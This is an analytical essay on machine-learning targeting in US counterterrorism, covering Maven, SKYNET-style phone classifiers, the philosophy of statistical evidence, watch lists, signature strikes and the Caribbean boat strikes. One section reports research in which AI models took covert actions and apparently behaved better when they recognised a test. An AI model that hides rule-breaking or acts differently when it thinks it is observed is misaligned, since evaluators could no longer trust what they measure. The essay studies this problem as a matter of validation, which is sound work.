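| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. The minimum toll was 0.39 deaths per strike in the first period and 0.52 in the second. At the earlier rate, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

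The change in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence by itself, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

The more serious difficulty is that US operations changed in other ways at almost the same time. In March 2017, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules would probably produce more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without Maven.

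The old rules applied for about 15 of the 24 months before Maven arrived and for none of the 24 months after. A stricter comparison would drop those 15 months and begin in March 2017, leaving nine months under the new rules without Maven. That is probably too short for a clear answer. An even better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes in the same place and period that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

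The military may not always know whether machine learning helped to choose a target. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said that machine learning helped to identify the targets in that night's raids. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played a part in the strike, and then that there was "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Without such records, the military cannot use its own mistakes to measure a system's error rate.

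Shabibi concludes only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. A spokesperson for Palantir, whose software displays Maven's results, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was "critical" to protecting civilians. The Somali figures do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because the change in rules could have hidden a modest improvement as easily as it could have created the appearance of harm.

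The study also includes a case that would have counted as a success in a test of object detection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the men in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

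Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes The Intercept as saying that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because the models had trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, but it shows why a good result in one country is a poor guide to performance in another.

### Models that may recognise a test

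Language models, such as the one Israeli military intelligence was developing from intercepted conversations, are harder to validate than random forests. A random forest gives every phone a number, so a tester can set the threshold anywhere and count the mistakes. A language model answers in words, and although an analyst can ask for a rating from 0 to 100, the number may change if he rephrases the question, and sometimes even if he repeats it.

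Suppose a model flags an innocent man as suspicious in three out of ten runs on the same file. An analyst who runs it once has a 30% chance of getting the wrong answer. If he runs it five times and acts on any flag, the chance rises to 83%, assuming the runs are independent. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the whole procedure, including the wording of the question and the number of runs. A tester has to keep the procedure constant and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

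A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for one of the models, o3.

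The models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the situation was probably a test. When researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it identified the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, in which case the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4%.

That experiment was about deception, and nobody has shown the same effect in a model that rates suspects. But it could arise if test files are easy to tell from real ones. A model that has learned to be careful with a test file containing a tidy biography and an obvious trap may not be careful with a folder of half-translated phone calls. SKYNET's random forest could not have made such a distinction, since it received the same 80 measurements for every phone.

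Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested commercial models from eight companies on hypothetical targeting tasks in 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, many of the models regularly marked a school in Minab, Iran, as a military objective on satellite images. A strike on that school had killed more than 100 children earlier in the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school more often than any other model. Anthropic replied that Vals had assessed image recognition, not the model's competence in any real military operation.

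This test was independent, whereas no independent test of SKYNET has been made public. However, Vals could examine only commercial models and had to guess how a military might use them. In another Vals experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 helped pick out civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children, in synthetic drone images. It then objected that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people". The model apparently treated the invented scene as real, so recognising a test can't explain its behaviour on that occasion.

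An agency could keep a model from recognising a test by running it on real incoming files for several months without showing anyone its answers, then comparing them with what investigators independently found. The agency would still need a reliable way to find out who the people in the files were.

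## Whether a score can justify suspicion of one person

Even if the NSA had built a much better model, and 99% of the phones it flagged belonged to couriers, many lawyers and philosophers would still object to treating one of the owners as a courier because of the flag alone. The 99% applies to the flagged owners as a group, and any one of them may be an exception.

### The gatecrasher

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a well-known puzzle of this kind. A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, John, with these numbers as their only evidence. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not, and it is 99% likely that John did not pay. Yet most people who study the question think the court should not find against him,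 though they would accept a video of him sneaking in, even if such videos were wrong 1% of the time.

A classifier's flag may have the same defect. Two men might travel between Peshawar and Lahore on the same days, switch their phones off for hours and rarely make calls, though one is an al-Qaeda courier and the other is a reporter who covers al-Qaeda. SKYNET's random forest would give them the same score. Whether that score is evidence against either man depends on what is wrong with the case against John.

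### Evidence with the right cause

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, looked for the answer in the causal connection between evidence and event. In her example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith into a parked car late at night. She cannot see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operates six in ten of the town's taxis. That makes it 60% likely that the taxi was Red Cab's, but the company's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it. A witness's report that the taxi looked red would be a different kind of evidence, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to him. Evidence that Red Cab had given a drunken party for its drivers that evening would also be different, because the party would explain the accident.

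Thomson suggested that people have this causal link in mind when they ask for "individualized" evidence. She argued that if a jury relies only on Red Cab's share of the taxis, a true verdict is "just luck" for the jury. She did not claim that individualized evidence is always more reliable, and she accepted that eyewitnesses are often wrong.

By this standard, the evidence against the courier is better than the evidence against John. The courier goes to Lahore to deliver messages, so his work explains his travel, whereas the other spectators' failure to pay doesn't explain anything John did. But the reporter's work explains his travel equally well, and the forest has no data on why either man went. Thomson noted that Mrs Smith's belief that she saw a taxi deserves less weight the more private cars on the road are disguised as taxis. In Pakistan, the reporters, salesmen and lorry drivers who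 travel like couriers probably far outnumber the couriers.

Some of the forest's 80 features may have had no causal link of this kind. If one feature was a proxy for a man's home region, and the forest raised his score because several known couriers came from there, the reasoning would be the same as counting Red Cab's taxis.

### Beliefs that follow the facts

Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person who holds it would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket who has not heard the result may correctly believe that it lost, but he would believe the same if it had won. If the ticket had won, someone who had checked the numbers in a newspaper would probably have known, because the newspaper would have printed his numbers. John's case is like that of the ticket holder who has not heard the result. If John had paid, the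 figures for the crowd would have been practically the same, and the court would still have found against him.

The random forest does fairly well on this test. It flagged only 0.008% of phones chosen at random, so it probably would not have flagged the courier if he had been a shopkeeper in Peshawar, though it might have if he had driven a lorry to Lahore. Its precision was still very low.

| Evidence | Share of innocent people it counts against | Share of those it counts against who are guilty |
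|---|---|---|
| Being in the stadium | 100% | 99% |
| A flag from SKYNET's second forest, if there are 100 couriers | 0.008% | 1.1% |

The flag therefore has the opposite weakness to the case against John. It has high sensitivity, so it catches most real targets, but nearly everyone it flags is not a target. Sensitivity cannot be the only thing that matters when real targets are this rare.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo has proposed that the law use a different test, safety. Roughly, a belief is safe if someone who formed it in the same way could not easily have been wrong. An analyst who correctly believes that a flagged man is a courier does not have a safe belief, because 88 out of 89 beliefs formed that way would be false. In their reply to Pardo, *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre doubt that safety has much value in law, but it comes closer than sensitivity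 to explaining what is wrong with a list that consists almost entirely of innocent people.

Enoch and colleagues also point out that people want to know why a reliable eyewitness turned out to be wrong, but if a court relied on odds of 70%, they respond to a mistake only with the attitude that "you win some, you lose some". An agency that expects 4,400 false alarms has little reason to ask why the reporter was one of them, so it may never notice that its model tends to flag reporters by mistake.

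### Accuracy as the only standard

Other critics reply that all evidence is probabilistic and only the number of mistakes should count. Suppose an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time says a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident. In a second case, nobody saw the bus, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. Enoch and colleagues point out that the law will generally accept the eyewitness and reject the market share, although each would mislead a court about 30 times in 100. Thomson answered that confidence in a causal link may itself rest on statistics, and that a court can still insist on being reasonably sure of the link.

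Enoch and colleagues concede most of this to the critics. They ask which of two legal systems a parent would choose for his children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. To choose the first, they write, would be "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism". They returned to the charge, as "knowledge-fetishism", in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

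They instead defend the law's caution by appealing to incentives. If a court would find against John whether or not he paid, the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket. The argument applies well to the reporter. Refusing to help al-Qaeda does not lower his score, but staying at home would, so a penalty based on the score would discourage reporting more than terrorism.

If only accuracy matters, the courier and the reporter are in the same position until someone learns more about them, because each is 1.1% likely to be a courier based on the flag alone. But that percentage depends on which group the analyst puts a person in, a difficulty that Enoch and colleagues mention and set aside. In this invented example, the owners of the 4,450 flagged phones include reporters, people who have been in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders, and people who fit both descriptions.

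| Group | Flagged phones | Couriers among them | Chance that the owner is a courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 4,450 | 50 | 1.1% |
| In contact with al-Qaeda's leaders | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Reporters | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Reporters in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

A reporter who has interviewed one of the leaders belongs to all four groups. An analyst who knows about the contact but not the man's job would put the chance at 25%, ten times too high. Accuracy alone is therefore a reason to find out a man's occupation before acting on his score.

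### "Reasonable suspicion" on the watch list

In American law, a police officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, a standard that requires less evidence than an arrest does. The government uses the same phrase in the rules for its master list, the Terrorist Screening Database, which officials check when someone applies for a visa or boards a plane. The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2014) is the leaked text of those rules.

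An official who nominates someone for the list must have "articulable" information that, together with rational inferences from it, reasonably supports the conclusion that the person is a known or suspected terrorist. "Mere guesses or hunches" are not enough, but the official does not need "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts," and a single uncorroborated source can suffice. If reasonable people could disagree about a case, the official should send the nomination forward for further review.

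Under the guidance, a nomination based on someone's links to suspected terrorists needs more support. The official must have specific information about what the person did, and it has to be "more than a label". A report that someone supplies false travel documents to al-Qaeda operatives would qualify, but a mere statement that he is a supporter would not. Contact with a suspect can support suspicion, depending on its nature and frequency, but neutral dealings such as repairs and deliveries do not count.

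A high score looks very much like a label, since it does not describe anything the person did. But an official could leave the score out and list the trips and phone calls behind it. One of the guidance's examples of suspicious behaviour is travel "for no known lawful or legitimate purpose" to a centre of terrorist activity. An agency that has only a phone number, and does not know who owns it, knows of no legitimate purpose for any of the owner's trips. The guidance warns that such behaviour may be innocent and that officials must consider it together with everything else they know, but they may know almost nothing else about a newly flagged phone.

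In *What's Wrong With the Government's Rules for Watchlisting*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that the standard is circular, because it lets officials list people who are "suspected of being suspected terrorists", and that the rules amount to a presumption in favour of listing. This criticism is a little one-sided, since the guidance also requires an objective factual basis. But that requirement is hard to enforce, because officials don't need concrete facts to meet it.

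The watch-list number beside Ahmad Zaidan's name does not establish that anyone had found reasonable suspicion of him. The number came from TIDE, a database that feeds the master list. By the ACLU's figures, only about 680,000 of the 1.1 million people in TIDE were on the master list in December 2013. Even the master list included some foreigners, such as relatives of suspects, for whom the government did not claim reasonable suspicion.

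### A ground for suspicion, or a reason to look for one

Legal scholars have studied the same problem in policing under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches and stops but generally does not protect foreigners abroad. Their arguments therefore apply to the NSA's Pakistani suspects only by analogy.

In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), the law professor Andrew Ferguson argues that courts developed reasonable suspicion for "small data", the few facts an officer has when he sees a stranger doing something odd and must justify a stop. An officer who can search large databases may be able to find enough facts to justify stopping almost anyone. Ferguson expects that police will eventually single out people whom nobody has seen doing anything wrong, "not because of who they are but because of the data they left behind". He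 fears that a rule meant to protect people from unreasonable stops would become "a means of justifying those same stops".

Michael Rich, another law professor, examined the models themselves in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016). An officer normally establishes what someone did and then decides whether it suggests a crime. Informants and databases help with the facts, but until now only people have made the inference. An automated suspicion algorithm takes over part of it. Rich writes that if the algorithm's output cannot establish individualized suspicion by itself, it has to be one part of "the totality of the circumstances", the whole set of facts that a court considers.

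Others take firmer positions. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* argues that a prediction, however accurate, cannot justify a search of one person. In *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, Simmons (2016) thinks algorithms could judge suspicion far more accurately than officers do, so police would stop and search fewer innocent people. He adds that the law must first overcome several obstacles, including the risk that a model will rely on race.

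For SKYNET, these positions lead to much the same conclusion. At a precision of 1.1%, even someone who cares only about accuracy should treat a flag as a reason to look for evidence. The positions would differ on a model that was right 90% of the time. Simmons's argument would support letting police act on its flags, at least if it made fewer mistakes than they do. But Thomson held that a person needs to be surer of his grounds when a mistake would do others more harm, and a flag falls far short of the certainty needed for a strike.

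Rich's approach also risks double counting. An analyst who adds "he often travels to Lahore" to "the model flagged him" may see two reasons for suspicion, when the travel already counted towards the flag.

### Circular corroboration

Double counting is harder to spot when the flag has passed through several offices. Suppose a forest flags the reporter's phone, and the agency tasks his selector because of the flag. Another office sees that the selector is tasked, assumes somebody had a good reason, and nominates him for a watch list. A third analyst then finds a flag, a tasking order and a watch-list entry, and mistakes them for three independent grounds for suspicion.

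The flag alone gives odds of 1 to 88 that the man is a courier. Suppose the analyst believes couriers are 20 times as likely as other flagged people to have a tasking order, and also 20 times as likely to have a watch-list entry. If the analyst treats the two as independent evidence, he will multiply the odds by 400 and conclude that the man is 82% likely to be a courier. But if both records followed automatically from the flag, they are no further evidence, and the chance is still 1.1%.

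Under the 2013 guidance, officials who encounter a listed person collect information about him that may go into his record, so an airport interview can add to the record even if he says nothing incriminating. A colleague who phones him every day may also be listed, because frequent contact with a suspected terrorist can help to justify suspicion. Each man's record then includes regular contact with a suspected terrorist. The guidance tries to prevent this by asking for specific information about the relationship, but that only works if someone knows that the two men share an office.

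The same loop can make a model look better than it is. The SKYNET team found 21 tasked selectors among the forest's top 500 and took this as a good sign. If the NSA had then tasked another 100 people from that list because of their scores, a repeat of the test would have found 121, and the forest would have appeared nearly six times as good without any improvement.

However, evidence that an agency finds by following up a flag is not always circular. Suppose the agency listens to the courier's calls because the forest flagged him, and hears him arrange to deliver a message to an al-Qaeda commander. That is new evidence, because the agency would probably not have heard such a conversation if he were innocent. The tasking order and the watch-list entry would exist even if he were innocent. To tell the two kinds of evidence apart, an analyst needs to know why each item is in the file, and he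 cannot learn that from a watch-list number alone.

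## Signature strikes: attacking people for a pattern of behaviour

To put someone on a watch list, officials have to know who he is, or at least think they do. The United States has often killed people without knowing that much, in signature strikes, which target unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. A personality strike targets a particular, identified person. In a lecture at UCLA, the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller gave as an example the 2011 killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen.

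A strike that starts with a model's score could be a personality strike or a signature strike. It is a personality strike if the agency uses the score to find a man and works out who he is before killing him. If the agency kills whoever is carrying the high-scoring phone, it is a signature strike based on a pattern that a computer learned.

| Basis for the strike | What the attacker believes | How the attacker can be wrong |
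|---|---|---|
| Identity | This man is a known militant, and he is here | The file is wrong, or someone else is here |
| Signature | People who behave like this are militants | Other people behave like this too |
| Model's score | This phone's user resembles known militants | The examples are wrong, or other people resemble them too |

Most known signatures are rules that a person can apply by watching. Signature strikes are also much older than drones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* quotes Colin Powell's memoirs, which describe helicopter crews in the Vietnam War firing in front of suspicious-looking men of military age. If a man moved, the crew took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. Movement was very poor evidence of hostile intent, because people naturally move when shot at.

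### Pakistan and Yemen

In 2008, the Bush administration loosened its rules for CIA drone strikes in Pakistan. Operators no longer had to confirm that a suspected leader was present. According to a press report quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), they could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians low.

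President Obama inherited the practice. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, when the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency didn't necessarily know who the men on the ground were, Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." But he soon accepted signature strikes, and they became more frequent. In 2012, he also allowed them in Yemen.

The government has never published a list of its signatures. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* gives two examples: carrying weapons at a place that terrorists are known to visit, and communicating with known terrorists. The New York Times reported in 2012 that State Department officials had complained about how the CIA applied such criteria, saying that men loading a truck with fertiliser could be bomb-makers or farmers.

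Attacks on unknown militants may have made up most strikes in both countries, according to a ProPublica article by Cora Currier that Cole (2013) reposted as *How the US Decides Drone-kill People*. Heller's *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior or mid-level figures. Heller assumes that the United States could have identified only these 40 or so beforehand. That is probably too strict, since an agency can learn a foot soldier's name, but the CIA is unlikely to have known who most of the other 460 were.

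Some critics believe that software chose these people. Cori Crider, a lawyer formerly at the human rights organisation Reprieve, makes this claim about Yemen in *Killer algorithms*, published in The Jordan Times. A drone strike killed two relatives of Faisal bin Ali Jaber, whom she had met. One was a village policeman and the other an imam who preached against al-Qaeda. Crider argues that because the United States had few informants in Yemen and relied on intercepted signals, an algorithm must have flagged the men and a human "almost certainly" fired on its recommendation. In the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the digital rights campaigner Usama Khilji (2026) similarly calls the 2008 strikes one of the earliest uses of AI in warfare.

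Neither cites a document. An agency can collect signals in bulk and still let analysts decide what counts as suspicious, as SKYNET's analysts did when they wrote their questions about travel to Lahore. The courier experiment also came four years after signature strikes began. Crider's account may be true of some strikes, but no public evidence shows that a classifier chose the target of any signature strike in Pakistan or Yemen.

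### "Near certainty" and the deaths of two hostages

In May 2013, Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", a category that then included Afghanistan. Officials needed near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that the attack would not injure or kill non-combatants. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

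The rules did not end signature strikes. A "terrorist target" did not have to be a named person, and the full policy, which the government released in 2016, also covered targets such as vehicle bombs. According to The Wall Street Journal, Obama had secretly exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from the requirement of an imminent threat to Americans.

In January 2015, a US drone strike on a compound near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan killed Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda, and two of the group's hostages: Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor abducted in Lahore in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker abducted the following year. When Obama disclosed their deaths that April, he said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that this was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians present. The White House acknowledged that the operators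 had not known which individuals they were attacking. It maintained that they had met the near-certainty standard but had been wrong.

The operators were right about the compound, but a hostage whose captors never let him outdoors does not appear on a drone's camera, however long it watches. Suppose that one such compound in 50 contains a hostage. If surveillance would reveal him 90% of the time, seeing no sign of a hostage reduces the chance that one is there from 2% to 0.2%. If surveillance would reveal him only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 1.9%. In that case the hundreds of hours of surveillance provided almost no information about whether a hostage was there, though they may still make an analyst feel much more certain.

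The surveillance also produced a wrong count of the people in the compound. According to press reports, analysts had counted four, but after the strike they saw people remove six bodies.

Five months later, a signature strike in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. US officials told The Washington Post that the CIA had not known he was among those it was attacking. The agency had not known who was present in January either, so neither the success nor the disaster is much evidence of how well it usually chose its targets.

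### Looser and tighter rules after 2017

Each later president has rewritten Obama's rules. In 2017, the Trump administration dropped the requirement that a target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and let lower-ranking officials approve more attacks. It still generally required near certainty that no civilians would be killed, but allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported in March 2021 that in some countries this standard still applied to women and children, but "reasonable certainty" was enough for adult men.

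This exception mattered most for signature strikes. Nearly everyone an attacker is likely to mistake for a militant is an adult man, so the rule gave less protection to the people most at risk of being attacked by mistake.

The Biden administration returned decisions about strikes to the White House in 2021, and in October 2022 it restored the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. But such rules did not apply in declared areas of active hostilities or to most strikes in self-defence. On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Kabul, a drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because it had stopped at a building they associated with the Islamic State. They watched men load containers into the car and concluded that it was carrying a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike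 killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

No published account attributes the Kabul strike to a classifier. People watched an ordinary working day and interpreted each new event in light of what they already suspected, so watching longer gave them more events to misinterpret.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, relaxed the limits on air strikes again and widened the range of people commanders could attack, according to press reports. By then, the administration was preparing to use the methods of the drone war against drug smugglers.

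### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard. It was the first strike in a campaign against vessels that the administration accuses of smuggling drugs for "designated terrorist organizations", groups on a secret list. By the end of November 2026, the campaign had killed at least 246 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. The military has usually announced strikes with a video and a statement that intelligence had confirmed the boat's involvement in trafficking, but it has not published the intelligence.

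Officials have contradicted one another about whether they know who is being killed in the boat strikes. In December 2025, the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said, "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are." The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) contrasts this with the accounts of seven government officials, who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a briefing in October 2025, told The Intercept (2025) that the briefers said they did not need to identify the people on a boat, only to show "a connection to a DTO or affiliate". At another briefing, in which Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio took part, lawmakers heard that US forces often did not know who was aboard before they attacked,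 according to a CNN report relayed by Latin Times.

Even for the first strike, accounts differ on whether the government knew whom it was attacking. Pentagon officials said they knew the identities of all 11 people, according to *Killing Spree*, a report by Isacson and Walsh for the Washington Office on Latin America, which opposes the strikes. But an official admitted that targeters considered only one of the 11 a member of a designated group and the other ten "affiliates". Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the government "might have known one or two", as quoted in Techdirt's *Military Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Murdered Human Trafficking Victims*.

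Most of the accounts from closed briefings come from Democrats who oppose the campaign, but the written orders are reportedly consistent with these accounts. According to a Washington Post report cited by Isacson and Walsh, the order that governs the strikes requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard belong to or are affiliated with a designated group, but does not require positive identification of anyone. General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, who runs the campaign, told Congress that the military selects targets by both their activity and their membership of such a group, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026).

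The boat strikes are therefore signature strikes in substance, though officials do not use the term. The pattern includes the boat's route and activity, and some link between the people aboard and a designated group. It apparently does not have to include drugs or weapons. Senator Tim Kaine said in June 2026 that targeters use three criteria, which he was not allowed to disclose, but that evidence of narcotics on the boat was not one of them. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, said the presence of weapons was not one either.

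Much depends on the meaning of "affiliate". Jacobs said she was told that an affiliate could be "as much as three hops away" from a member. If each person has 40 contacts, a member has up to 40 people one hop away, 1,600 two hops away and 64,000 three hops away. The true numbers would be smaller because people share contacts, and the military may count only certain kinds of connection. Even so, three hops could include nearly everyone in a small fishing port.

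"Reasonable certainty" has no published numerical value. If it meant an 80% chance that each man was an affiliate, and the four men on a boat were judged independently, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were affiliates. In practice, the judgments are not independent, because good intelligence about a smuggling run is usually good evidence about its crew, though it is much weaker evidence about passengers. People who know the boat traffic along the Venezuelan and Colombian coasts told El CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, that boats often carry drugs out and bring passengers back. Rear Admiral Brian Bennett said "They could be" when asked in a classified briefing whether human trafficking victims might have been on the first boat.

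Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, the Coast Guard found no contraband on about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion of smuggling. At that rate, about 13 of the 67 boats the military had destroyed by mid-July 2026 would have had no drugs aboard. This is a rough comparison rather than a measured error rate, because the military may have better or worse intelligence on the boats it destroys, and some crews throw their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reaches them. Mistaken strikes are also harder to discover than mistaken stops, because a missile usually destroys the evidence that a search would provide.

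By mid-2026, US forces had rescued three survivors, none of whom had been charged with a crime. Ecuadorian officials said they had received no evidence that would allow them to detain the one returned to them. Representative Adam Smith said he had told his briefers that, by their account, they needed less evidence to kill a man than to detain him. The administration may also let a guilty man go to protect its sources, which a trial would require it to reveal, but that would not strengthen the case against him.

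### Did an algorithm choose the boats?

No source reports that an algorithm selected a boat for attack or rated the people aboard. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, an article in the newsletter The After-Action Report, makes a circumstantial case that Project Maven may have helped. It notes that Southern Command has used Maven for years, and cites an unnamed official who said that Maven had already helped to detect more than three dozen suspicious vessels. Maven's vision models are also good at tasks like finding small boats across a large area of ocean.

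The command refused to say whether it used Maven in the strikes. A source familiar with the operations told the newsletter that Special Operations Command was adamant that it had not. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand raised the use of AI in lethal decisions at a hearing in March 2026, Donovan described the previous night's targeting process: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His answer does not rule out that software prepared the data. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Southern Command Completes 68th Lethal Drug Boat Strike*, the command uses unmanned systems to identify and track targets, but this does not require AI, since a person can watch a drone's camera.

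Even if Maven found every boat, it would have shown only where the boats were. The claim that a man on board is three hops from a cartel has to come from another source, such as intercepted calls or an informant. The Pentagon's inspector general may reveal more in an ongoing review of how Southern Command processes its intelligence and whether it followed the military's six-phase targeting procedure.

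### Whom an army may attack

The law of armed conflict does not require an attacker to know a target's name. In a war between states, soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because of the uniform they wear. In a conflict with an armed group, they may attack members who fight for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross limits this to people whose continuing function is to take a direct part in hostilities, which leaves out recruiters and financiers. The United States takes a broader view of membership. Everyone else is a civilian, and soldiers may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example by planting a bomb.

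Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The United States never ratified the treaty, and the Pentagon's legal manual long denied that there was any such general rule. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. Neither text sets a percentage for how much doubt forbids an attack, and few lawyers think that the slightest doubt is enough.

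An attacker must also take feasible precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A drone crew that can watch a house for a week without being shot at can verify much more than an infantryman under fire, who may have two seconds to decide, so the crew is legally required to do more.

All of this applies only in an armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law allows the state to kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life, as when police shoot a gunman who is about to fire. Trump claims that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many specialists reject this, and Isacson and Walsh call the boat strikes murder. If the specialists are right, accurate targeting would not make the strikes legal, because the military could not lawfully kill an unarmed man even if it had correctly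 identified him as a smuggler.

### Heller's sorting of the signatures

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, took the signatures that journalists had reported and tested each against the law of armed conflict. He sorted signature strikes into three groups and rejected the idea that they are all lawful or all unlawful.

| Heller's assessment | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks | Someone who plans an attack is taking a direct part in hostilities |
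| Inadequate | Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Living somewhere is not taking part in hostilities |
| Dependent on context | Armed men travelling towards a conflict | They may be fighters on their way to a battle, or armed for another reason |

The inadequate example resembles a method the Obama administration reportedly used to count the dead, which counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. Using that method to choose targets would reverse the presumption of civilian status.

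Context determines how much can be inferred from seeing armed men on the move. Suppose that 90% of the groups of armed men driving towards a particular battle are going there to fight, and that only 2% of such groups are going to fight in a quiet district of the same province, where most men own a rifle. A drone's camera would show the same trucks and rifles in both places, but they would be good evidence that the men were going to fight only near the battle.

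An adequate signature is also useless if the observer misreads what he sees. Planning an attack makes someone a lawful target, but a camera high above a courtyard shows only some men talking. Heller's classification covers which behaviour would justify an attack, while the cases of the fertiliser and the water containers raise the separate question of whether that behaviour took place.

Heller then applied human rights law, which governs strikes outside armed conflict. He concluded that it would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of armed conflict would allow.

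### For and against

Defenders of signature strikes point out that armies have always killed people they could not name. The laws of war do not require an artillery crew to learn the names of the soldiers in the opposite trench. Armed groups gain an advantage by fighting without uniforms, and if their enemies could attack only people they had identified by name, most of the groups' fighters would be safe until they opened fire. Waiting can also get people killed. If a drone crew sees men loading rockets near the border and spends the night trying to identify them, the men may have fired the rockets at a base by morning.

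A US official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes had, according to Heller's abstract as reproduced in *Drones* (2012). The comparison omits the total number of people killed by each type of strike, so it doesn't show which was more accurate. If signature strikes killed ten times as many people in total, they were much less accurate than personality strikes. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of US Targeted Killing* (2023) observes that the long legal debate over targeted killing has paid little attention to whether it works.

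The argument from tradition is convincing for the men with the rockets and for anyone in uniform, but much less convincing for a gathering of men in a tribal area. A uniform is a good signature because soldiers wear it to be recognised and civilians have good reason not to wear it. In Waziristan, carrying a rifle or meeting other men who carry rifles is so common that it does little to identify a fighter.

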